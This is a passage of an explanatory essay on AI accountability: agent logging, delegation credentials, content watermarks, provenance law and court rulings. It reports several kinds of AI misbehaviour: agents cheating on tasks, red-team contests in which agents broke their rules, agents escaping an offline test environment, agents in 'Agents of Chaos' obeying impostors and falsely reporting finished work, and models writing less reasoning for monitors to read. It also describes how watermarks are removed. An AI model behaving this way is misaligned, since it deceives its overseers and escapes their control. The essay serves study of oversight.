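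All these rates depend on someone recognising the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark therefore has known loopholes planted in its tasks so that software can detect their use.

Deliberate attack is a harsher test than temptation. In a contest that Gray Swan organised and AISI hosted in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to misbehave, and about 62,000 of them, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Every agent broke its own rules at least once, and the violations included illegal financial transactions, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. In another Gray Swan contest, in November 2026, 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3 per cent for the most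 resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least. The two contests used different models and targets, so their results do not show a trend. Even at 0.3 per cent, a fraudster who sent the office agent a thousand messages could expect about three to work.

### How well outside limits hold

There is less evidence on limits outside the model. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* reports a test in which five frontier models were told to cheat. Adding one fixed rule at the point where a model calls a tool cut successful cheats by roughly 79 per cent. This was a security vendor's own experiment, and the remaining cheats presumably got through because no single rule covers everything an agent can do. Isolating agents from the internet can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of an offline test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

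Engineers can close some of these gaps by proving that the surrounding software works. In formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that a piece of code has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers all the inputs in its range, not just the ones a test would try.

The most relevant example for confining an agent is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of the system and controls what every other program can reach. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4, running on a common type of Arm processor, prevents a program from obtaining information it is not authorised to have. Together with earlier proofs, this shows that an attack on an unimportant program cannot spread to a critical one, provided that a published list of assumptions holds. If the office agent ran in one compartment and the payment software in another,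 these proofs would cover the separation between them.

Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used the AI model Claude to write them for 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the project turned existing fuzz tests into proofs, and how Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Fuzz tests feed a program random input to see whether it crashes. The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points and assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

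A library that never crashes may still return wrong answers, and the proofs do not cover code that those entry points never reach. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the property that was proved. Users must also trust the statement of that property, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof. This trusted part can be fairly small. Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal, described by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) in *AlphaProof Code*, run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model. They are an unusually clear example of controlling an AI system from outside, since nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the rest if a sound checker rejects any step that does not follow.

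None of these proofs covers how a language model behaves, and it is hard to see how one could, because a requirement such as "the agent never drafts an unfair invoice" has no mathematical definition. The rule "no payment leaves without a clerk's recorded approval" can be defined mathematically, but it describes ordinary code.

### Is learning easy to fence in?

Taken literally, the 2019 claim holds for language models too. The developer decides when training stops, and an office agent that runs on a fixed model cannot rewrite it. Developers can also choose which part of a network a given piece of training changes. Hu and colleagues tested one such method. During training, an automated monitor flagged attempts in which the model cheated, and the researchers confined whatever the model learned from those attempts to a designated set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output),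 which they removed afterwards. This could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned its intended task. Penalising flagged attempts, by contrast, can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor will miss. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work on the models that firms use.

Bryson and Theodorou were right that developers can control what a system changes about itself. In the robot, this limit was useful because people could read what it protected, which was three drives in a fixed order. Freezing a language model preserves billions of numbers whose effects nobody can list, along with any tendency to cheat that the model learned in training. Freezing therefore gives developers much less control over what a language model does, so they must also rely on limits on access.

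Limits on access also reduce an agent's usefulness more than the 2019 argument suggests. Constraint makes a chess program more efficient, but firms buy general agents for tasks that nobody listed in advance, and every permission they withhold leaves something the agent can't finish. An accounts office can accept that, since few bills must be paid immediately. A company whose agent repairs servers at night will be more tempted to grant broad access. By Bryson and Theodorou's standard, whoever granted the access should answer for it, but that depends heavily on being able to find out later who that was.

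## Keeping records that trace an act to a person

Finding out who gave an AI agent its access, or who released the version that misbehaved, requires records of how people built and approved the system and of what the system perceived and did. Bryson and Theodorou want developers to keep both kinds of record. They consider a system transparent enough if people can hold someone accountable for it, even without understanding the machine completely. They note that publishing all the source code can produce more information than anyone can take in.

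### How people built it

Most software teams use version control, a system that records every change to a program, who made it and when. Bryson and Theodorou want each developer to have a separate login and give a reason for each change, and they want teams to list the versions of any outside software and training data they used. They call it scandalous that developers commonly disregard where software libraries and data come from, and say that no technical obstacle prevents a better standard.

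When a system built on a language model causes harm, the cause may be a change outside the code, such as a new batch of training data, a switch to a newer model or one altered sentence in the agent's instructions, so these changes need to be recorded too. Test reports show what the developer knew before release, and a signature on the release shows who decided that the results were good enough. If New York had kept a signed launch decision for its MyCity chatbot, along with the test results behind it, the city council would have known whom to question and what to ask.

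### The crash log as a model

Bryson and Theodorou wrote in 2019 that within a week of every death involving a driverless car, newspapers had published what the car perceived, how it classified it, and what it was doing at the time. They credit the car industry's heavy regulation for the logs that recorded this information.

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. About two months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report using the car's own data. The sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic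 behaviour. The system was also not designed to alert the safety driver.

These few entries distinguish the software's failure to identify what it had detected from a decision that people at Uber had made in advance. Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, even though the log gave them grounds to question that decision.

### Logging duties in European law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the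 period.

Developers must keep the technical documentation, which records how the system was built, for ten years after the system goes on the market. It must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

These duties do not yet bind developers of high-risk systems. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

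Six months is also short. A rejected job applicant may take longer than that to learn that software was involved, and people usually have years to bring a legal claim. The Act does not generally require the event log to name anyone, though logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits must identify the people who verified each match. A deployer that rents its AI from another company may control only part of the log. Many ordinary agents, such as those that book travel, would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

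### Four records for an AI agent

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for tracking agents, Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues recommended identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In February 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI (2026), the initiative is to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity.

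Much of NIST's early work consists of questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how organisations could connect each act to a human's authorisation. Their draft deals with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), an official acknowledged that the American government has no unified system of its own for establishing agents' identities.

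The basic components are nonetheless fairly clear, and an agent needs four records.

Many people give an agent their own password. The log then shows the person's account, and nobody can tell whether the person or the agent acted. The same problem arises when an agent runs on someone's own computer under that person's account. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. A reader who commented on the post said the log would then show Alice's agent acting on Alice's authority, rather than Alice doing everything herself.

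*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace an AI agent's acts to a person using three linked digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation that authorises the agent to do certain things for a limited time. The user signs the delegation with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

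The expiry date protects the record as well as the money. NIST warns that anyone who obtains a simple access key can use it, so a stolen key can make the wrong agent or person appear responsible. A thief has less time to use a key that expires within the hour. In September NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting such credentials.

Whenever an agent makes a tool call, such as reading a file, sending a message or paying a bill, a log should store the time, the agent's identifier, the delegation it relied on, the exact request and the result. The software that carries out the request should write the entry, because the agent could leave something out if it wrote the entry itself. Booth and colleagues also want organisations to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. Otherwise an investigator might blame a user for an instruction the agent picked up from a fraudulent web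 page.

AI agents increasingly split up tasks and pass the parts to other agents, often from other companies. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the law student Anita Srinivasan argues that regulators should require a record of every hand-off. It would show which agent acted, who developed that agent, what instructions it received and what it produced. She points out that perhaps no human chose that combination of agents, and that a deployer may not know which ones worked on its behalf. Existing laws are mostly written for one developer, one deployer and one user. Permissions should also shrink at each step, so that an agent assigned to find a hotel cannot spend the whole travel budget.

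According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a gap remains even with all four records in place. Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. The paper proposes a registry that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person. Without a registry like this, a log may lead to a company account that nobody can connect to an owner.

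### A wrong booking, read backwards

Suppose Ines organises events for a small firm. She asks an AI travel agent to book a refundable hotel room in Portland, Oregon, for three nights at no more than $600 in total. The travel agent passes the job to a booking agent that another company built. On Friday Ines finds a $540 charge for a non-refundable room in Portland, Maine.

An investigator with all the records would start from the charge and work back:

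1. The payment record contains the booking agent's identifier and the number of its delegation. Ines did not use the card herself.
2. The booking agent's log shows that it requested a non-refundable room in "Portland, ME". Its delegation allowed one hotel booking of up to $600, so the payment software accepted the request.
3. The hand-off record contains the travel agent's message: "Hotel in Portland, three nights, up to $600." The state and the refund condition are missing.
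4. The log of Ines's request contains both. The travel agent therefore dropped them.
5. The travel company's version history shows that it had released an update eight days earlier to shorten messages between agents and so cut costs. An engineer's login is on the change and a product manager's signature is on the release. The test report includes no test of hand-offs.

The product manager can now explain why the company released the update without that test. The booking company also has to explain why its agent chose between two cities without asking which one the customer meant. If the hand-off message had included "Oregon", most of the explanation would have had to come from the booking company. Ines would have been partly at fault if she had typed only "Portland".

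The hand-off record matters most here, because without it each company could blame the other's agent and Ines could not show which company was right. The other records would still establish that she asked for the correct city and that somebody's software booked the wrong one.

### What live agents lacked

Agents in use in early 2026 fell far short of this standard. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave them email accounts, a chat server and broad control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, and the paper describes eleven cases.

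Agents in the paper obeyed people who were not their owners, and an impostor could pose as an owner. The paper distinguishes a displayed identity from verified authority. A signed delegation addresses this weakness because a stranger can copy an owner's name but not the owner's secret key.

The agents' own accounts of their work were also unreliable. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed that it had not. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its email program to keep something confidential. Its report would have led a reader to think the secret was safe, but the agent had not properly checked that the information was gone.

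Each agent kept a memory file and daily logs, but it could edit these and even its own operating instructions. A log that an agent can rewrite is poor evidence of what it did. The same concern appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three American agencies for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. It recommends securing the monitoring tools as well as collecting and retaining evidence.

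Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and gave the agents unusually loose permissions, so their cases show that these weaknesses exist, but not how common they are. Some attacks failed; one agent, for example, refused to help fake an email's sender. People also initiated most of what the agents did. This makes the confusion over authority more worrying, because agents that run unattended have fewer people around to notice an impostor.

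### Seeing why a machine acted

A log of actions may still leave out the reasons for them. Theodorou built a tool, ABOD3, that displays a robot's written plan on a screen while the robot runs. Each part of the plan flashes when the planner calls it, brightens with frequent use and then fades. Developers can also later match the display to a video of the robot to find out why it did something odd.

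Robert Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested the ABOD3 display in 2017 on people who were new to the robot. Observers who saw only the robot credited it with abilities it did not have. Those who also saw the display formed a more accurate picture of what the robot could do, though they also rated it as more intelligent. Bryson and Theodorou took this as evidence that a simple view of a machine's workings can correct unrealistic expectations. The researchers did not ask observers to assign blame after an accident, so the test doesn't show that people could use such a display for that purpose.

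ABOD3 works because the robot has a plan to display. A language model has no such plan, and the nearest substitute is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which developers can log. But AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this record is becoming less dependable, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have more control over what they do write. Investigators can still take leads from it and check them against the tool calls.

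### Finding the cause in the log

Investigators can read five entries about a hotel themselves, but a warehouse full of robots may produce thousands of messages before an injury. Some researchers have asked language models to read such logs and identify the agent and the step at fault. On a benchmark called Who&When, the best early method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

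Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose changing the log itself. Their system works in five steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages. Every message lists the earlier messages that prompted it and states the effect it should have.
2. At regular intervals the system computes a short digital fingerprint of all the messages so far and publishes it. Anyone who alters a message later will no longer match the fingerprint.
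3. After a harm, the software follows the references back from it and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. It re-runs the events without particular commands to find out which ones made a difference.
5. It compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties that people registered in advance.

Step 4 produces a grade between 0 and 1 for each agent. The grade is 1/(X + W), where X is the smallest number of acts that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is the number of other acts that the test must hold fixed. If one command alone caused an injury, X is 1 and W is 0, so the agent that gave it gets a grade of 1. If two robots each pushed a load hard enough to injure someone, both acts would have to change to prevent the injury, so each robot gets ½. The grades need not add up to 1, and they don't represent each agent's share of any compensation.

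The final verdict separates cause from fault. An agent may have broken a duty without affecting the outcome, or followed all its duties and still helped cause it. Du and Chen took this structure from negligence law, but they intend the verdict to serve as evidence for courts and insurers, not to replace their judgement.

The first test of Audita used teams of language models solving school maths problems, with three sets of 480 cases. Each method's score is the distance between its grades and the true ones, so lower is better. A language model acting as judge scored 0.589, the best rival method 0.223, and the version of Audita that does not need the correct answers 0.159. In 95 to 98 per cent of the failures, one agent made a mistake and another failed in its duty to catch it, so any method that names a single culprit gets these cases partly wrong.

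The second test used simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. Audita graded every type of accident perfectly. It blamed nobody in 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none". A company that uses a chatbot to read its logs should therefore be careful about accepting the culprits the chatbot names.

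The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Du and Chen built the simulator and defined the true grades with the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. They have not tested Audita on physical robots or working commercial systems. The comparison of signed and unsigned logs is more informative. When the researchers added forged messages to an unsigned log, an innocent party got the blame in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed log. Deleting messages made the grades less precise, but the system flagged each gap and named the author of the missing message.

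Even so, the method depends on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can re-run the system exactly, which requires a frozen copy of the model. If a company hosts the model and may change it, re-runs give only statistical evidence. If nothing can be re-run, the benefit disappears. The old logs in Who&When do not allow re-runs, and on them a stripped-down version of Audita named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than all three language-model judges. The second assumption is that agents communicate only through the recorded channel. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination elsewhere, the method missed part of the responsibility, although it did not assign too much blame to any agent. The third is that nobody steals a signing key.

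People also have to agree on the duties. When Du and Chen changed the list of duties but not the facts, the finding of fault flipped in about 70 per cent of cases. A log can't show whether a booking agent should ask which Portland the customer means, and the companies involved would probably prefer different answers.

### What records cost

A log detailed enough to clear Ines also shows where she sleeps, when she travels and what she can spend. An assistant that handles someone's email and shopping would leave a far more intimate record. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of internet engineers, Flanagan (2026) asks why people want to identify agents at all, and what this means for those the agents act for. A hotel probably needs to know that somebody will pay and that an agent has permission to book, but it doesn't need that person's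 name in every message. The travel company could hold the name and reveal it only when there is a dispute. Published fingerprints like Audita's could help, because they let outsiders detect tampering without reading the messages.

Hand-off records also reveal business secrets, such as a company's suppliers and instructions, and an exact re-run may require access to the model. A developer has a good reason to keep these from competitors, but it can also use that reason as an excuse to hide a mistake. An independent examiner bound to secrecy could review the material, and a court may be able to order disclosure, but a customer who lost $540 is unlikely to spend the time and money on either.

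An organisation can save money by keeping logs and never reading them. Asking people to approve every action as it happens is no substitute for reading the logs, since NIST warns that users who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Software can flag unusual entries and staff can read a random sample of the rest, but they need time to do this and the authority to act on what they find. Someone outside the organisation must also be able to demand the record. Investigators with that power step in after a fatal car crash, but not after a smaller harm such as a waiter losing tips.

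## Marking what AI has made and answering for it

The text, pictures and sound that a company's AI produces reach people who will never see the company's logs. Engineers can give these people evidence of where the content came from by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a statistical pattern in the content. Both point to the software that made it, and courts, publishers and professions have had to decide separately who answers for what the software produced.

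### Signed records

The main industry standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded. Such a record can show, for example, that a designer's picture of a flooded street came from an AI image generator.

1. The generator writes some statements about the picture, known as assertions, for example that an AI model created it.
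2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if even one bit of the picture changes. The record will sit inside the same file, so the calculation leaves the record out.
3. It also computes a hash of each assertion, lists all the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest.
4. Checking software recomputes the hashes. If they match and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the picture or the assertions since the signing.

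The checker can then display the signer, the tool and any recorded edits. imgkey's *C2PA manifest structure*, a page on an anonymous technical site, includes a sample manifest from April 2026. The manifest lists a program (Adobe Photoshop), its version number and the time, but no person's name.

A valid signature does not make the assertions true, because a dishonest signer could label a fake "taken with a camera". C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification therefore bases trust on the signer's identity and leaves the choice of acceptable signers to a separate Trust List, as imgkey's *C2PA overview* explains.

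The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites delete such data when someone uploads a file. The checker then finds no manifest, but most genuine photographs have none either. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial, in the video's description. C2PA partly remedies this loss with a second link between picture and record, either a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. According to imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings*, this link survives moderate changes that would break the exact hash. A checker can use it to look up a lost manifest if somebody stored a copy.

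### A pattern in the words

Text pasted into an email has no file to hold a manifest, so the mark has to be in the words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a simple way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and gives every possible next word a probability. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to select part of the vocabulary, seemingly at random. It makes these favoured words slightly more probable. The selection changes with each preceding word, so readers are unlikely to notice anything odd. A checker who has the key can reconstruct each selection and count the favoured words without running the model. The checker then calculates

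z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of words checked, γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours each time, and G is the number of favoured words in the text. Someone writing without the key would use about γT of them by coincidence. The bottom line of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number.

When γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the checker counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

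The checker also has to choose a threshold. A university that checked a million human-written essays and treated any score above 4 as proof of AI would wrongly accuse about 32 students. With a threshold of 2, it would wrongly accuse about 23,000. Short texts are harder to judge, because a 50-word passage with the same 65 per cent share of favoured words scores only 2.1. These figures treat every word as a separate coin toss, which is not quite right, because a repeated phrase repeats any favoured words it contains by chance. A careful checker therefore counts each repeated pair of words only once.

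The same arithmetic gives the share of marked texts the checker would catch. If a model picks favoured words 70 per cent of the time, about 96 per cent of its 200-word passages will score above 4. If editing lowers the share of favoured words to 60 per cent, only about 11 per cent will. The mark is also weaker where only one word fits, as in a quotation or a line of computer code.

Experiments confirm that editing weakens marks. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and his colleagues found that after people paraphrased a marked text, the checker needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. The winners of a contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, reported in 2025 that they had removed 95.7 per cent of the invisible image watermarks they attacked, with little damage to the pictures.

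Other detectors look for an AI-like style and need no mark. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only one of the detectors they tested, the commercial product Pangram, could keep false alarms to 0.5 per cent or less and still catch AI text reliably. At 0.5 per cent, the university with a million essays would accuse 5,000 innocent students. Watermark detection can produce far fewer false alarms, but it works only if the AI's developer added a watermark and the writer left most of the words unchanged.

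### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require marks or have set a date for them. The dates have moved more than once:

| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| China: visible labels, and marks in the file's metadata | 1 September 2025 |
| EU: labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text; notice to people talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: machine-readable marks, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
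| EU: machine-readable marks, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| California: marks in images, video and sound; a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California: large platforms must show users the marks they find | 1 January 2027 |

Article 50 of the European AI Act requires developers to mark AI-made sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events. The July 2026 amendment gave older systems four extra months, until 2 December, to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, describes the duties as binding on all systems at once, but the difference stopped mattering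 when the extension ended. FEDIL's update puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with Article 50. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the drafters accepted that no single technique is effective and robust enough. Signatories therefore use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and developers offer a way for journalists, researchers and the public to check content. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not xAI or the image company Midjourney. Article 50 also applies to companies that did not sign, but they have to convince regulators that their own methods are adequate.

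California's AI Transparency Act covers developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, but it doesn't cover AI-generated text. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026.

### From the tool to a person

California's law requires the hidden mark to contain the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It does not require the user's name, and it bars the free detection tool from displaying personal information it finds in the content. This protects people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a satirist or a witness to police violence, but it also means that the victim of a deepfake learns which program made it and not who asked for it.

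C2PA lets people add their names if they want to. *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification from Creator Assertions, describes a signature, separate from the tool's own, that binds a named person or organisation to the content. Fraudsters have no reason to add this signature, unlike people who are proud of their work.

China's rules go further. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the company must first get the user to agree to take over the duty of labelling it. The company must also keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The authorities can use this record to trace the content to a person, which makes it easier to hold people accountable but also makes anonymous dissent more dangerous.

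Under the European rule on text, deployers need not label an AI-written article on a public matter if a person has reviewed it and someone has taken editorial responsibility. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories of the code commit to having a natural or legal person who holds that responsibility. A publisher who is responsible for the article is more useful than a label to a reader whom it has defamed, because a label doesn't give the reader anyone to sue.

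### Google's own statements

A German court has gone further and made a company answer for AI text that no editor had approved. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had wrongly tied two Munich publishers to scams, subscription traps and "dubious business practices", according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating the statements.

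Vetrugno explains the Munich court's reasoning in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* German courts had treated a search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm done by the pages it finds, liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an overview is different because it combines its sources into a new account and contains assertions that appear on none of the cited pages. Google introduced the system and controls its algorithms, so the court treated the assertions as Google's own and held the company directly liable.

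Google could not rely on the lighter duties of a search engine either. Courts had granted those because nobody could use the internet without search, but this court reasoned that people can manage without overviews because the links already let them navigate the internet.

Google also argued that users can check the answers. The court replied that an overview reads as a complete answer and carries no visible warning that it may be wrong. This leaves open whether a prominent warning would have changed the result. New York added such a warning to its MyCity chatbot after the press exposed the chatbot's errors. But a warning does little to help a publisher whose customers have already read that it runs scams.

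The ruling is provisional. *The German Court Ruling That Proves Google Is Responsible*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, relays a Reuters report that Google is appealing. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. A Hamburg court applied personality-rights law to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and a higher court in Hamm relied on unfair-competition law in May 2026. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose view would carry far more weight than a regional injunction.

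In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier welcomes the Munich ruling. He argues that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, and that a lighter rule for AI would reward the company for replacing those people. He points to Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

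The cost to companies could be large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 per cent of overviews, and calculates 16,000 wrong summaries a second from Google's five trillion searches a year. That is an upper limit because it assumes that every search produces an overview. Most of the mistakes harm nobody. He accepts that liability could end many current uses of AI agents. Google might respond by withdrawing overviews about named people and businesses, which would be some loss to users but would protect those with the most to lose. The injunction only stops the false statements. Other rules govern compensation, including claims that an AI system is a defective product.

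### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts needed no new legal theory to hold lawyers responsible for AI-written filings, because a lawyer already signs every filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were. In June 2023 a New York judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for failing to check ChatGPT's output and for standing by the invented cases after the court had questioned them. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

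Penalties have since risen. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama found that fines were not stopping the practice. She removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, ordered them to show her decision to their other clients, and referred them to the state bar. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated.

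By the end of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected hundreds of such incidents from courts around the world, many involving people who represented themselves. Research on ordinary crime suggests that punishment deters best when it is likely, and an invented case is fairly likely to be found because the opposing side looks it up. The count is growing even so, but that could reflect wider use of AI and closer scrutiny rather than weak deterrence, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors.

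The rule works well at identifying who must answer, even if it deters imperfectly. A judge can rely on the signature without finding out why a model invented a case or whether its text carried a watermark.

### Who signs a proof

Mathematics has a similar custom, in which the human author of a proof receives the credit and vouches for the result. AI has unsettled this custom because, when an AI system finds the proof, the credit and the responsibility for the result may belong to different parties.

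Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, agrees and argues that human scientists should oversee the AI carefully, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions about the research. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, applies the same idea to books, responding to Denmark's culture minister, who had said that an entrepreneur who used AI on his autobiography did not write it himself. Bjerre argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text, whoever or whatever produced the sentences.

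The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Of the August preprints, 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. One of the values of mathematics it lists is that specific authors take credit for results and "assume responsibility for their correctness". Several mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The newsletter Silicon Reckoner defends the Declaration but concedes that the Declaration's position is a political statement that can't be proved from an abstract concept of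 an author.

Researchers who work with AI have signed their papers in different ways. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, argued that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel", according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). On a physics paper in February 2026, an OpenAI manager appeared as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

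Bubeck is describing what Bovens called the problem of many hands, and a company byline is one of Bovens's answers to it. A company can correct or withdraw a paper and can lose its reputation over a bad one. Naming the model in the byline would help show where the proof came from, but nobody could hold the model accountable. The physicists' arrangement gives the AI some credit and still leaves a person whom readers can question.

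Even a computer-checked proof needs someone to vouch for it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page announcement that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that the proof fills 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. No human could check that many lines, and with Lean nobody has to. But, as with verified software, someone still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem, and the Leiden Declaration warns that errors can enter in the translation between computer code and the concepts mathematicians use. Because Alpöge put his name to the announcement, other mathematicians know whom to ask. Readers of a paper signed only "OpenAI" depend on the company to choose someone who will reply.

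## Human oversight of AI decisions

A person who oversees an AI system is supposed to notice a wrong decision before it takes effect, correct it, and stop the system if it keeps going wrong. Governments like this arrangement because it lets agencies and companies use AI while leaving the final decision to a person. But it protects people only if overseers notice wrong decisions, and experiments suggest that they often don't.

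### When a person in the loop is in control

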